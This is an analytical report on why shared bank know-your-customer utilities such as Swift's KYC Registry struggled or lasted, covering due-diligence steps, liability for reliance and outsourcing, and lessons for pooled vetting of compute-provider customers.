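# Shared bank know-your-customer utilities: why several struggled, and what that means for pooled vetting of compute customers

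## What banks must check, and which part of the work can be shared

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a firm's customer is and what risk the customer poses. Laws against money laundering and terrorist financing require banks to make these checks, and each bank has traditionally made them alone, even when several others already hold the same documents on the same company. A KYC utility is a shared body that collects customer information once, and sometimes verifies it, for many firms to use. Banks, software vendors and governments have all tried to build one. The bank Standard Chartered wrote in *How to make onboarding new Customers simpler, faster and better* (2019) that utilities had yet to take off outside a few specialist cases. The consultancy McKinsey judged in *A KYC–AML utility* that most had failed.

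Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government ensure that compute providers, which rent out the computing power used to train and run AI models, operate KYC schemes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the idea as a natural extension of KYC's success in finance. If every provider must check its customers, providers will have to decide, as banks did, whether to do the work together.

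Banks' duty to check customers starts with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets the international standard against money laundering. Countries put its current Recommendations (FATF 2012, last amended in June 2026) into effect through their own laws. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the Caribbean task force's copy of the rule on customers, lists four duties: identify the customer and verify its identity, find out who really owns it, understand the purpose of the relationship, and keep monitoring it. The legal term for these duties together is customer due diligence (CDD). *KYC Utilities and Beyond*, from CGAP, a financial inclusion partnership housed at the World Bank, notes that most people use "KYC" to mean only identification and verification, that others use it for all of due diligence, and that "KYC utility" is a commercial label with no clear definition.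 Two banks that agree to "share KYC" can therefore mean very different amounts of work.

### One company opens an account

Suppose a company that exports machine parts wants an account at a French bank. The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation sets out the steps the bank must take to vet the company. Most of the regulation applies from 10 July 2027, according to Shufti Pro's *EU AMLR compliance guide*. The bank is an "obliged entity", meaning the law requires it to carry out due diligence.

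The bank first identifies the company by recording its name, legal form, registered address, main place of business if different, and the names of its legal representatives. Where they exist, it adds the registration number, the tax number and the Legal Entity Identifier, a global code for firms. It also records anyone who holds shares or a directorship as a nominee, meaning in name only and on someone else's behalf. The bank must also check the identity of the finance director who signs the forms and their authority to act for the company.

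A company could give false details, so the bank next checks them against identity documents, reliable and independent sources, or an approved form of electronic identification. It normally does this before business starts. A bank may open the account earlier, but it must then block transactions until it has finished checking the customer and its owners.

Checking ownership often takes more work. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Say the exporter belongs to a Luxembourg holding company, which is owned by two sisters and a family trust. The bank has to follow the chain until it reaches people, take reasonable measures to verify who they are, and understand the structure well enough to be satisfied with the answer. EU countries keep central registers of beneficial owners, which the bank must consult as well as making its own inquiries. It has 14 days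 to report any material discrepancy between the register and its findings. If it exhausts every means and finds no owner, it records that fact and identifies the senior managers instead.

The bank then screens the company and its owners against lists of people and firms under financial sanctions, and works out whether anyone on those lists controls the company or owns more than half of it. It also checks for politically exposed persons, meaning holders of prominent public office, and for their relatives and close associates. After that, it asks why the company wants the account, how much money it expects to move, where the money comes from and where it will go.

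Once the file is complete, the bank rates the customer's risk. An exporter with a simple structure and nearby customers might get standard or simplified checks. If the same exporter sold through intermediaries in a country with weak controls, the bank might require enhanced due diligence, which means collecting more evidence and monitoring the customer more closely. The bank then decides whether to accept the customer. If it cannot complete the checks, it must turn the company away and consider filing a report with the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives reports of suspicious transactions.

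After accepting a company as a customer, the bank watches for payments that do not fit what it knows of the company, and screens it again whenever new sanctions come out. The bank must refresh its file at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else, or sooner if something relevant changes.

Sometimes the customer is a bank. A small bank in Ghana with no office in Europe, for example, may hold an account at a large European bank, which makes payments in Europe on its behalf. The large bank is called the correspondent and the small one the respondent. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together bank supervisors from around the world, expects the correspondent to look into the respondent's owners, business, controls against money laundering and past penalties (*Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing*, 2026).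 It does not expect the correspondent to repeat the checks on the respondent's own customers. A respondent with many correspondents therefore answers much the same questions many times, though the facts are the same whichever bank asks. The Committee sees no reason in principle for supervisors to object to shared utilities for these checks, provided the correspondent keeps final responsibility.

### Which answers change from bank to bank

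If the exporter then goes to a second bank for credit to finance its shipments, that bank will be checking the same registration number and the same two sisters. Standard Chartered observed that every bank completes similar steps to similar standards at this initial stage of establishing and verifying identity. The two banks' work differs in the later stages.

| Step | Same at every bank | Depends on the bank |
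|---|---|---|
| Identify | Name, legal form, address, registration number | Extra details for riskier customers |
| Verify | Whether the details match an independent source | How much proof is enough |
| Find the beneficial owners | Who owns and controls the company | How deeply to probe a complicated structure |
| Screen | Whether an owner is on a given sanctions list | How to handle near-matches and bad press |
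| Understand the purpose | The company's line of business | What this account is for, and the sums expected |
| Rate the risk and decide | The facts that feed the rating | The rating and the decision |
| Monitor and refresh | Changes of owner, address or director | The payments that pass through this bank |

The Basel Committee says the amount of evidence a bank needs depends on its risk assessment, including the type of applicant and the expected size and use of the account. A bank offering a small payments account and one offering a large credit line can therefore reasonably require different proof of the same address. A utility has to pick one level of proof. If the level is low, cautious banks will repeat the work, and if it is high, the others will pay for checks they did not need. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, may narrow these differences. Its *Consultation Paper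 on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) proposes common rules on the information banks must collect for standard, simplified and enhanced due diligence. The more precisely the law specifies this information, the more of the file a utility can prepare in a form that every bank will accept.

A customer's risk rating is harder to share. Under the Basel guidelines, each bank works from an assessment of its own products, customers and countries, so two banks can reasonably rate the same customer differently. EU law lets a bank hire a contractor for much of the work, so a utility can prepare the customer's file. But apart from an exception for certain investment funds, the bank may not hand over the decision on the customer's risk profile or the decision to accept the customer.

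### What a shared body is meant to fix

After shelving a national utility, the Association of Banks in Singapore set out the case for pooling in *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project*. The association argues that because each bank does KYC on its own, banks duplicate one another's work, customers give the same information several times, and criminals exploit differences in what banks know.

The most obvious problem is duplication. CGAP points out in *Collaborative Customer Due Diligence* that providers repeat the whole process whenever a customer opens an account somewhere new, and each must then keep its own records up to date. The expense leads some providers to avoid low-income customers, whose identities can be harder to verify and whose accounts earn little. Standard Chartered described banks going back to companies with complex affairs several times as new information came to light,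 and these companies go through this separately with each bank.

The information gap is a different kind of problem, because a bank often has no lawful way to find out whether another bank closed a customer's account over suspected illicit activity. If the first bank closes the exporter's account because the payments look like laundering, the exporter can still pass the second bank's checks with the same genuine certificate and owners. The Basel Committee tells banks to consider the possibility that a previous bank asked for an account to be closed over such concerns. But CGAP's *Customer Due Diligence and Data Protection* explains that anti-money-laundering laws forbid a bank to tell anyone else, including other banks, that it has filed a report on a customer. Bank confidentiality and data-protection law restrict much of the other information a bank could share.

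The three problems therefore don't all have the same remedy. Sharing certificates and ownership charts would reduce duplication and repeated questions. It would also help a little with the information gap, because a company with one shared record would find it harder to give two banks different accounts of its owners. But in the example, the second bank most needs to know about the first bank's suspicion, which these documents don't record.

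### Documents, facts or verdicts

How much a utility helps with each problem depends on what it holds. The simplest kind stores only documents. The exporter uploads its papers once and every bank with permission can fetch them, so the company does not have to send them again and the banks do not have to chase it for them. Each bank still reads and checks the papers itself, so it only has to trust the utility to keep them safe, current and unaltered.

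The next level up is a store of facts that somebody has already verified. India's Aadhaar, a national identity system that uses biometrics, works this way for individuals. With the customer's consent and a fingerprint scan, a bank can draw the customer's details from the database and fill in the account form automatically. CGAP stresses that the authority behind Aadhaar vouches for the data, so the bank can rely on it and has much less identification and verification left to do. A company with owners in several countries is a harder case, since no single authority can vouch for all of them. Sharing verified facts saves more work than sharing documents because the checking happens once. It also requires more trust, because a mistake in the record reaches every bank that uses it, and somebody has to be responsible for that mistake.

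The highest level is a shared verdict on the customer, which Russia has. Bank of Russia's *Know Your Customer platform launched* (2022) describes a system connected to every bank in the country. The central bank uses it to sort about seven million companies and sole traders into green, yellow and red according to their risk of suspicious transactions. Officially the rating is only an aid, and each bank makes its own final assessment. But if the bank and the central bank both rate a client red, the bank must immediately stop almost all of the client's transactions. By September 2025, according to Bank of Russia's *Suspicious transactions go down by 12% in 2025 H1* (2025), banks had used the platform's information to restrict the accounts of more than 178,000 high-risk firms and sole traders, while 97.3% of businesses on the platform counted as low risk. The central bank credits the platform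 with the fall in suspicious transactions, but this is the operator's own interpretation of a before-and-after figure, and suspicious transfers abroad did not fall over the same period.

Sharing a verdict saves the most work, since it covers part of the analysis as well as the checking, and it is the only one of these levels that directly addresses the information gap. It also does the most damage when the verdict is wrong, because a company with a bad shared rating can't escape it by trying another bank. Russia lets businesses appeal to a commission that includes government agencies and business associations. In October 2025, the Bank of Russia (2025) added advice on how to contest a high-risk rating that comes from its platform alone.

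A utility's label is a poor guide to its level. McKinsey's simplest model is called a "static" data repository, but it could hold reports of suspicious activity and customer blacklists, which are judgments about customers, alongside ownership data. McKinsey argues that the benefits grow with the amount of information shared, which is plausible, but more people must then trust the utility. According to Standard Chartered, banks must believe that the utility is competent, customers that it will protect their data, and regulators that it will uphold their standards.

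### Who runs it

Banks can own the utility. *The rise of the KYC Utility*, from IBS Intelligence, reports that five large Nordic banks announced such a plan in 2018, after a run of money-laundering cases in the region. A vendor can also build one and charge for access, as Thomson Reuters did with a database of corporate clients, or the state can run it, as in India and Russia. Some projects combine these types. In Singapore, the banks started the project and brought in the financial regulators, the companies' registry and the government's data infrastructure. *Regional KYC utilities*, from FinTech Futures, describes a regional body taking the lead in Africa. Global banks saw African banks and companies as high risk, which made cheap trade finance hard to get, and the African Export-Import Bank wanted to make due diligence on these firms credible to the global banks. Access to finance was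 not among Singapore's three problems.

McKinsey, which advises banks, prefers utilities that banks lead. It argues that vendors look for revenue from extra products, and that banks give little attention to ventures in which they have invested little. These arguments have some merit, but McKinsey's own example of runaway costs is the Singapore project, which banks led. Even if bank ownership aligns incentives, a dozen institutions may still have to agree on one design. CGAP separately warns that charging for access may shut out smaller firms.

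Unlike banks and vendors, the state keeps many of the registers that everyone else checks against, and it can change the law so that a bank may rely on the result. A vendor can check a company as carefully as the state can, but it cannot change the rules on whether a bank may then skip the same check.

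## Choosing what to pool: how the Swift KYC Registry works

Correspondent banking is an obvious place to pool KYC work because the same questions are asked repeatedly. Swift, a cooperative owned by financial institutions, runs the network banks use to send payment messages. When it opened its KYC Registry in December 2014, the 7,000 correspondent banks on its network had about 1.3 million relationships with one another. Each relationship meant exchanging documents, often every year, according to *Swift Launches KYC Registry* (Flanagan, 2014).

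Swift decided what to pool with a working group of 12 large correspondent banks, and settled on a standard set of documents and facts about each bank. Swift staff check the set, and the banks that read it make all the judgments about risk.

### From upload to decision

To join the registry, the small bank in Ghana that has an account at a large European bank names two administrators, who assign roles to their colleagues. A "submitter" enters the bank's data and uploads supporting documents. These include certificates of incorporation, banking licences and declarations of ownership, according to Euromoney's *Swift reveals documentation to be included on KYC register*. Some categories of the form once had more than 300 data fields, and a bank had to finish a whole category before it could submit any of it. In November 2021, Swift split the categories into smaller modules and hid questions that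 do not apply to a given type of institution, according to its *KYC Registry Baseline 3.0*.

The Ghanaian bank can have a second employee approve the draft before it goes to Swift, whose staff then review it. Swift's *KYC Registry onboarding guide* (2022) puts the average turnaround at three days: one to review the draft, one to amend it if necessary, and one to validate and publish it. Swift's staff correct minor errors if the bank has authorised them to, and otherwise go back to the submitter.

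Other members cannot yet see the published record. The European bank has to request access, and employees of the Ghanaian bank with the role of "granter" decide whether to allow it, according to Swift's *KYC Registry onboarding guide*. They can admit a single branch of the European bank rather than the whole group, and they can withdraw permission later. The Ghanaian bank pays nothing to contribute or share its data. The European bank pays a standard fee for the record, and all its users can then consult it at no extra cost, according to Swift's *KYC Registry*. It also receives a notification whenever the Ghanaian bank updates its data.

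The European bank then makes its own risk assessment, because the law leaves it responsible for the result. The registry offers no rating, but Swift sells further evidence, such as news reports about a bank and a profile of the bank's message traffic with sanctioned or high-risk countries, which the bank can choose to share. Swift had seen demand for risk scores before the launch, but Luc Meurant, who ran its compliance services, told Euromoney that third parties would have to provide them.

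### What Swift checks

Swift's *Transforming KYC across your banking relationships webinar FAQs* describes the checks most fully. Swift's staff check that the data match the documents and that the documents meet Swift's requirements for content, format, validity date and language. If the Ghanaian bank enters a shareholder's stake as 30% but its ownership declaration has 40%, Swift should catch the mistake. In a reply to a consultation by central bankers, Swift (2015) wrote that its checks are factual and require no judgment.

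Swift describes no step in which its staff check with a company register that a certificate is genuine, or investigate whether the declared owners are the real ones. If the Ghanaian bank left a hidden owner out of both its declaration and its data fields, the two would match and the record could pass. Swift promises on its onboarding page that its staff make sure everything is "correct, compliant and safe", but going by the checks it describes, "correct" means only that the record is consistent with the bank's own paperwork. Swift validates documents only in English, French, Spanish and Dutch. It publishes documents in other languages unvalidated, and checks only the English translation, if there is one.

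Euromoney reported before the launch that banks would remain liable for the accuracy of the information and would therefore have to check it again, though verifying a detail is usually easier than finding it. In its 2015 reply, Swift argued that banks should ideally be able to rely on a well-run utility without repeating its checks. It conceded that their ability to do so might be limited until someone set an independent standard for utilities or audited their procedures.

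The consultation came from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), in which central banks set standards for payment systems. In its final report of July 2016, the committee called KYC utilities a useful starting point for due diligence. It also warned that if banks did not know how far they could rely on a utility's data, they might go on collecting their own and so have little reason to pay for the utility. The committee thought central banks were unlikely to be able to set up an accreditation scheme themselves, and suggested that other authorities, industry bodies or auditors might help.

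Banks also disagree about how recent a record must be. The contributing bank sets an expiry date for each document, and the system alerts it when the date approaches. But Swift noted in 2015 that some banks, though not all, needed to know that a counterparty had reconfirmed its information within the past 90 days. A record can therefore be too old for some banks even if none of its documents have expired.

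### What to ask a bank

A shared record is useful only if it answers the questions correspondents ask. In 2016 the CPMI found that each utility had its own template and that there was no standard set of information. Swift had told the committee that others were better placed to decide what a common template should contain.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, proposed an international due diligence registry for correspondent banking in 2002 and published its first questionnaire in 2004, but banks treated that questionnaire as a minimum and added to it. According to the group's *CBDDQ Statement, Oct 2017* (2017), the central bankers' consultation prompted a full rewrite. The group built the new version, the Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire (CBDDQ), from the questionnaires its member banks already used. It asks how a bank controls the risks of money laundering,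 terrorist financing, sanctions breaches and bribery, and has included a section on fraud since 2023.

In an announcement dated one day after the group's statement, Swift (2017) said that members could answer every question in the CBDDQ directly on the registry. It estimated that the registry now covered up to 90% of the information correspondent banks typically require.

Each bank fills in the questionnaire about itself, and two senior people have to sign it: the head of the correspondent banking business and the group's head of financial crime compliance or money-laundering reporting officer. A correspondent can ask further questions, but the Wolfsberg Group's *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0* tells banks not to add them to the template. This keeps the template identical for everyone, so the Ghanaian bank can answer it once and both sides can see which questions are extra.

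The questionnaire had a good chance of becoming the standard because smaller banks wanted accounts at the banks that wrote it. Those banks committed to adopting it early, and most of their respondents already knew the questions. The Basel Committee, the FATF and other international bodies welcomed it, but adoption took time. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2018), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, noted that large banks had committed to implementing the questionnaire by the end of 2019. In May 2019 the board reported that the industry had not yet widely adopted the Wolfsberg measures, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Reports on Progress to Address Correspondent Banking Declines* (2019).

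A shared list of questions also doesn't settle which answers are good enough. In 2017 the Wolfsberg Group expected a completed questionnaire to satisfy the FATF's recommendation on correspondent banking. In its later FAQs, the group expects the questionnaire only to "act as a baseline to help satisfy" that recommendation, and it lets each bank apply its own risk appetite. Each correspondent also decides when a respondent must move to a new version of the questionnaire, so two records on the registry may not cover exactly the same questions.

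### What Swift's membership figures count

More than 20 banks had joined when the registry opened (WatersTechnology, *Swift's KYC Registry Goes Live*). To recruit both sides of the exchange, Swift waived the 2015 reading fees for banks that contributed their own data and promoted the registry to their correspondents (WatersTechnology, *SWIFT Officially Launches KYC Registry*). In January 2016, Swift announced that more than 2,000 institutions had signed up (Swift, 2016). Nearly 4,100 banks had joined by late 2017 (WatersTechnology, *Swift Eyes Industry Standard with Open KYC Registry*). By February 2019, the registry included nearly 5,200 of the more than 7,500 banks on the Swift network (Deichler, 2019, *Will SWIFT'S KYC Registry Be a Game Changer?*). In 2026, Swift's website gives the number as over 7,700 institutions.

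The registry has grown, but it is unclear exactly what Swift is counting. Elsewhere on the same web page, Swift gives the number of financial institutions as "almost 6,000", plus more than 60 central banks. Swift's *KYC Registry Info sheet* (2026), dated March, gives a figure of more than 8,000 institutions. Companies and other non-banks may account for part of the difference, or the lowest figure may be out of date. Standard Chartered, which helped develop the registry, wrote in January 2019 that over 3,000 banks were using it, but Deichler's figure a month later was nearly 5,200.

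Some of the counts may also include several parts of one bank. Swift has described the registry's members as institutions, banks and entities, and Barclays alone had 80 entities to put on the registry. In 2015 Swift identified members by the codes it uses to route messages, which it acknowledged do not match legal entities exactly. Shares of message traffic are less affected by this problem, and they show that the busiest banks joined early. The registry's members accounted for two-thirds of Swift's traffic in late 2016 and more than 80% by 2020.

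How members use the registry once they have joined is also unclear. *A secure, global platform for sharing KYC data*, an earlier version of Swift's web page, states that more than 7,000 institutions used the registry both to publish their own data and to receive other banks' data, but not how many do each, or how often. The distinction matters because publishing is free and reading costs money. Swift could count the Ghanaian bank as a user even if it joined only because one large correspondent asked it to, and never read another bank's record. Swift could also count the European bank as a user even if it downloaded the Ghanaian bank's licence and then emailed for a fresh copy anyway.

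A more useful measure would be the re-check rate, the share of the pooled work that a member repeats for itself. If every bank that read a record repeated every check, the registry would still save the Ghanaian bank some of the work of sending documents, but it would save the European bank little beyond the search for them. Swift's membership figures don't show whether banks repeat the checks or rely on the record.

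### How much work it saves

Swift's best-known claims about savings come from a November 2016 press release, when the registry had just passed 3,000 members. Swift (2016) wrote that the registry covered more than 80% of the data and documents a bank needs for due diligence on a correspondent, and that customers who answered its survey spent an average of 45% less time on each counterparty. Some global banks reported savings of up to 60% on additional work such as collecting information about owners and board members.

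A bank that finds 80% of the items it needs in one place has not necessarily saved 80% of its time, because the missing items may be the hardest to get. The 45% figure is closer to what a bank would want to know, but Swift surveyed its own customers when they were only beginning to read one another's data, and it did not say how many answered. Banks already using the registry routinely were probably more likely to have a saving to report. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that some early users saved a good deal of time, but it is weak evidence about the average member.

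Bankers sounded more cautious a year earlier at Sibos, Swift's annual conference. David Scola, global head of coverage at Barclays, said banks still had to convince their own compliance teams, who were unsure whether they were willing to use documents from a central repository. As Risk.net reported in *Sibos*, he argued that a repository was no less secure than sending the same papers by email or fax. It would also notify the bank of each new document, whereas the bank usually asked clients for papers once every one, two or three years. Even so, uploading Barclays' own documents had taken surprisingly long, and the bank had finished 50 of its 80 entities.

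David Howes, a senior compliance officer at Standard Chartered, was on the same panel and supported the registry. He hoped it would take over routine data validation so that staff could concentrate on the business a client was bringing in, but he thought it was too early to tell whether the bank was benefiting.

A bank can therefore join the registry, and be counted in Swift's figures, before its compliance department has agreed to rely on anything in it. Reliance was still an open question in 2019, when Damian Glendinning, a former treasurer of the computer maker Lenovo, asked in Deichler's article whether banks' risk managers and regulators would accept the registry's documents if something went wrong. Marie-Charlotte Henseval, Swift's head of KYC compliance, replied that regulators do not tell banks which source to use. She added that all the large banks used the registry, which she took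 as a sign that it was working for regulators. That is some reassurance, but regulators could still refuse to accept a source after a failure, even if they had not objected to it before.

### Companies and other newcomers

Swift has tried several times to widen the registry beyond the banks on its network. In 2017 it admitted supervised financial institutions that were not connected to Swift, as WatersTechnology's *Swift Opens KYC Registry Membership* reported. According to its current web page, Swift again restricts access to Swift users.

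The larger step was to admit ordinary companies. Swift (2019) announced in February that all 2,000 corporate groups on its network would be able to join. It opened the service to them in December, after a trial with 16 banks and 18 corporate groups, including BMW, Spotify and Unilever.

Companies were harder to fit to one template than banks. No common KYC standard for companies existed when Swift announced its plan, and Glendinning suspected that checks between banks were much more uniform. Swift says the registry covers up to 80% of requirements for companies, compared with 90% for correspondent banks. DBS, a Singaporean bank that joined the project, said the rules vary across Asia.

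By April 2021, more than 50 banking groups were using the registry with their corporate customers, according to Swift's *Making compliance checks easier for corporates* (2021). More than 6,000 banks were using the registry as a whole. Corporate use was clearly much narrower, although the two figures are not directly comparable because one banking group can contain many banks. Swift was pleased with the response and later wrote that many of the largest global companies had joined, but it did not give the number of companies either time. It acknowledged that some companies had held back for fear that a new system would not last, and a manager at Deutsche Bank said that others did not realise they could use it. Swift had hoped to admit companies from outside its network eventually, but its website still lists only companies connected to Swift.

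Swift then announced plans to open the registry to brokers, fund managers, insurers and lenders in *The KYC Registry continues to foster trust across our community* (2021). Those on its network could use it by January 2024, according to Swift's *Streamlining the KYC process for Non-Banking Financial Institutions* (2024). Swift again followed an existing industry standard, adding a questionnaire from the International Securities Services Association. It does not say in either announcement how many of these firms take part.

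### Why it lasted

The registry may have survived because it pools documents about a narrow class of regulated customers who are also its members. Each part of this explanation is plausible, but some matter more than others.

Limiting the registry to documents and facts kept Swift out of arguments about who is too risky to serve. But other utilities also collected documents, and several had withdrawn by 2019, so this choice cannot fully explain why Swift's registry lasted.

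The narrow class of customers probably mattered more. Banks hold licences, answer to supervisors and do broadly similar business, which made a single questionnaire possible. Their information is also fairly easy to share. Meurant told Euromoney that members were not especially worried about data security, partly because the registry would hold institutional information about banks that was not highly sensitive. When Swift extended the registry to companies, it kept the operator and the basic method, but coverage was lower and use was narrower. That result fits the explanation, but it is only a rough test, because the corporate service was little more than a year old when Swift published its figures and companies had less experience of the registry.

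Membership gave banks a reason to supply data as well as read it. A large bank is a correspondent in some relationships and a respondent in others, so it can save work on both sides. A small bank in a country that others consider risky can use the registry to show foreign banks that it has nothing to hide. Companies supply data without reading anyone else's, and according to Glendinning some of them saw Swift as a bankers' club.

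Henseval gave a different reason in The Paypers' *Digital Onboarding and KYC Report 2020*: Swift is a cooperative and was not looking for a specific return by a certain date. Banks take a long time to change their policies, and Swift could wait for them. It also started with thousands of potential members on its network. These advantages could have kept even a mediocre registry running for years. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the narrow scope, because the banks on the registry also own and fund Swift.

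Standard Chartered argued from the registry's example that "niche" utilities might suit complex customers better than mass utilities, because they can design their process around one type of risk. The best candidates would be customers that need accounts at several banks and share a specific risk that calls for enhanced checks, provided the banks can agree on a standard. It suggested politically exposed persons, charities and money service businesses, such as money-transfer firms. All three groups have reported trouble getting bank accounts.

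The argument is good, but it fits some of the three examples better than others. Money service businesses are the most like correspondent banks, since they move money for others and a questionnaire could cover their controls. Charities vary far more in what they do. Politically exposed persons are individuals, so a utility would have to hold the kind of personal information that the Swift registry's founders were glad to avoid. All three may also need a bank willing to accept the risk of serving them, which shared documents cannot provide. The CPMI cautioned that utilities would not immediately help banks that had already lost their correspondents find new ones. Likewise, a charity that every bank considers too risky would still have no account, even if its file were complete and up to date.

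## Deciding who answers when a shared check is wrong

If a bank relies on a record in Swift's registry that turns out to be wrong, the bank still answers to its supervisor. This limits how much work any utility can save, because a bank that will be blamed for mistakes has good reason to check for them itself.

Suppose a utility holds a file on the company that exports machine parts. The file names the two sisters and the family trust as owners, but the utility's staff missed a convicted fraudster who controls the trust. A French bank uses the file to open the account, the fraudster launders money through it, and the supervisor finds out.

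The bank's duties, and whether it can blame anyone else, depend on the legal basis on which it used the file. It could have used the file as information for its own checks. It could have hired the utility to do the checks in the bank's name, which is outsourcing. Or it could have accepted another regulated firm's completed checks in place of its own, which is called reliance.

### Three ways to use someone else's work

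*Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lets a bank compare what a customer has told it with information from a consumer reporting agency, a public database or another source, and check references with other financial institutions. The source of the information can be almost anyone, including an unregulated firm, so a KYC utility easily qualifies.

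A bank that uses a shared utility still has to reach its own reasonable belief about who the customer is. It must record which methods it used, what they showed and how it resolved any substantive discrepancy, and keep that record for five years. If the utility's file disagrees with the companies' register, the bank has to resolve the discrepancy. If the check turns out to be wrong, the bank can tell its supervisor that the utility seemed a sensible source to trust, but it is still responsible for the failure because the check was its own.

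US law is less strict about ownership. Under eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, a bank may rely on what a company tells it about its owners unless the bank knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the answer. It must then verify the identity of each person the company names. An American bank that accepted the exporter's signed statement in good faith could therefore have met this requirement without hearing of the fraudster. A utility's fuller file might leave the bank more exposed. If the file contained an old news story linking the fraudster to the trust, a supervisor could argue that the bank had reason to doubt the statement.

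Outsourcing lets the utility do more. Under Article 18 of the European Union's 2024 regulation, the utility does not have to be an obliged entity. The bank must check that the utility is qualified, notify its supervisor before the work starts, sign a written agreement and inspect the work regularly. The utility then counts as part of the bank, so it can consult the central registers of owners on the bank's behalf. The bank must also be able to explain to its supervisor why the utility works as it does and how this reduces the bank's own risks.

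The bank remains "fully liable" for anything the utility does or fails to do. If the utility misses a fraudster, the bank is in the same position as if one of its own employees had. Besides setting the customer's risk rating and deciding whether to accept the customer, the bank must itself approve its risk assessment, its internal policies and the criteria for spotting suspicious transactions. It must also file its own reports of suspicious activity, unless the contractor is an obliged entity in the same group and the same country.

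These conditions suit one bank with one contractor better than twelve banks sharing a contractor. The utility has to apply the policies of each bank that hires it, so twelve different rulebooks would require twelve versions of the work unless the banks agreed on a common policy, which each must still approve for itself. Each bank also has to notify its supervisor and run its own controls, so the utility could face twelve rounds of inspection. Article 18 has no provision for the banks to commission one inspection together, which they might prefer. The EU authority AMLA must issue guidelines on outsourcing by 10 July 2027 and could settle the point there.

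Reliance works differently because the other firm has already checked the customer for its own purposes. Suppose the exporter has an account at a Dutch bank, which found the sisters and the trust but also missed the fraudster. Under Articles 48 and 49 of the EU regulation, the French bank may accept the Dutch bank's work on the exporter's identity, its owners and the purpose of the relationship. The two banks need a written agreement, and the Dutch bank must hand over the information, and copies of its evidence if the French bank asks for them, within five working days. The French bank does not have to impose its own policies on the Dutch bank or inspect it as it would a contractor. The Dutch bank's information about the purpose may not help much, though, because the exporter may want its Paris account for a different reason.

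In the EU, a bank can save work by relying on another bank's customer check, but it keeps the ultimate responsibility if that check is wrong. If a French bank relies on a faulty check by a Dutch bank, the Dutch bank may also be held responsible, since it had the same customer and the same duty, but its mistake doesn't excuse the French bank.

### Why banks usually cannot rely on a utility

The French bank cannot rely on a utility in this legal sense, however careful the utility is, unless the utility is itself an obliged entity. Article 3 of the regulation lists the obliged entities, which include banks and other financial firms, auditors, notaries, estate agents, gambling companies, art dealers and professional football clubs, but not KYC utilities. In principle, then, a bank could rely on an estate agent's checks on the exporter but not on a KYC utility's, even though checking customers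 is all the utility does.

The reason is that the estate agent has its own legal duty to check the customer and keep records, and its supervisor can penalise it for doing the job badly. A utility normally checks customers only because its contracts require it to. If it gets careless, its members can complain, sue or leave, but an anti-money-laundering supervisor generally has to act through the banks.

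The rules also assume that the other firm knows the customer. According to the FATF's notes on its standard, the third party will usually have its own business relationship with the customer and will apply its own procedures. The US rule requires the customer to have an account or a similar formal relationship with the other institution, or to be opening one. That institution has seen the exporter's payments, or soon will, and it suffers if the exporter turns out to be a front. A utility that only keeps files has no accounts, so it would probably struggle to meet this requirement even if it became a regulated firm.

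A utility can work around the problem by passing one bank's completed checks to another, so that the second bank relies on the first and the utility only transfers the file. The banks would still need written agreements, and a single contract among all the members would make more sense than one for each pair, which would mean 66 contracts for twelve banks. But this pools only checks that some bank has already done, and doesn't give the banks a specialist body that does the checking for all of them.

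Legislators could instead add utilities to the list of obliged entities. Banks could then rely on a utility directly, and a supervisor could inspect it. The utility would also face penalties of its own, and a small vendor might decide the business was no longer worth the risk.

### How the rules compare

FATF Recommendation 17 sets the international standard on reliance. Countries do not have to allow reliance, but those that do must follow the Recommendation's conditions. The UK's version is regulation 39 of its Money Laundering Regulations 2017.

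| Rules | Whose checks a bank may use | Which checks | Main conditions | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF Recommendation 17 | A firm under supervision for due diligence and record-keeping | Identity, owners, purpose | Obtain the information immediately, and copies on request without delay | The relying bank |
| EU Regulation 2024/1624, Articles 48 and 49 | Another obliged entity, or a foreign one under equivalent rules and supervision | Identity, owners, purpose | Written agreement, with information and copies within five working days | The relying bank |
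| UK 2017 regulations, regulation 39 | Another firm under the regulations, or a foreign one under equivalent rules and supervision | Identity, owners, purpose | Obtain the information immediately, and arrange to get copies immediately on request | The relying bank |
| US identification rule, section 1020.220(a)(6) | A federally regulated financial institution that deals with the same customer | Any procedure in the bank's identification program | Reasonable reliance, a contract and a yearly certificate | The other institution, if the bank met the conditions |

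The EU provisions apply from 10 July 2027. AMLA's guidelines on reliance are due by the same date, so banks may not learn how supervisors interpret the conditions until the conditions take effect. The UK regulations are similar and also allow outsourcing, as long as the agreement leaves the bank liable.

Of the four, only the United States offers anything like a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects a firm from penalty for someone else's error if the firm met stated conditions. The text of the U.S. rule lists three conditions for relying on another institution but does not cover what happens if that institution makes a mistake. The protection comes from the explanation that the U.S. Treasury and the banking agencies gave when they issued the final rule in 2003. They said they would not hold a bank responsible for the other institution's failure if the bank's reliance was reasonable and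 it had the required contract and certificate. A bank that missed any of the conditions would be fully responsible.

The conditions are demanding. The other institution must be subject to federal rules on anti-money-laundering programs and have a federal financial regulator, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A Dutch bank regulated only in Europe would not qualify, though an EU bank may rely on an American one if the American rules are equivalent. The other institution must also certify every year that it has put its anti-money-laundering program in place and will carry out the specified parts of the relying bank's identification program.

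That last condition matters for pooling because the US rule requires the other firm to promise to perform the relying bank's procedures, while the FATF standard lets the firm follow its own and the relying bank accept the result. Under the US rule, a bank that has already checked the exporter in its own way may therefore have to confirm that its work also meets the second bank's requirements. Two banks can do this by comparing two documents, but twelve banks would want to agree on a common program before starting a network.

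The protection is also narrow. The identification rule does not relieve a bank of any other duty, according to the eCFR, so a bank that could blame another institution for misidentifying a customer would still have to report suspicious payments. The rule on beneficial owners has the same three conditions for reliance, which suggests that regulators would treat a missed owner the same way, though that rule doesn't say so either.

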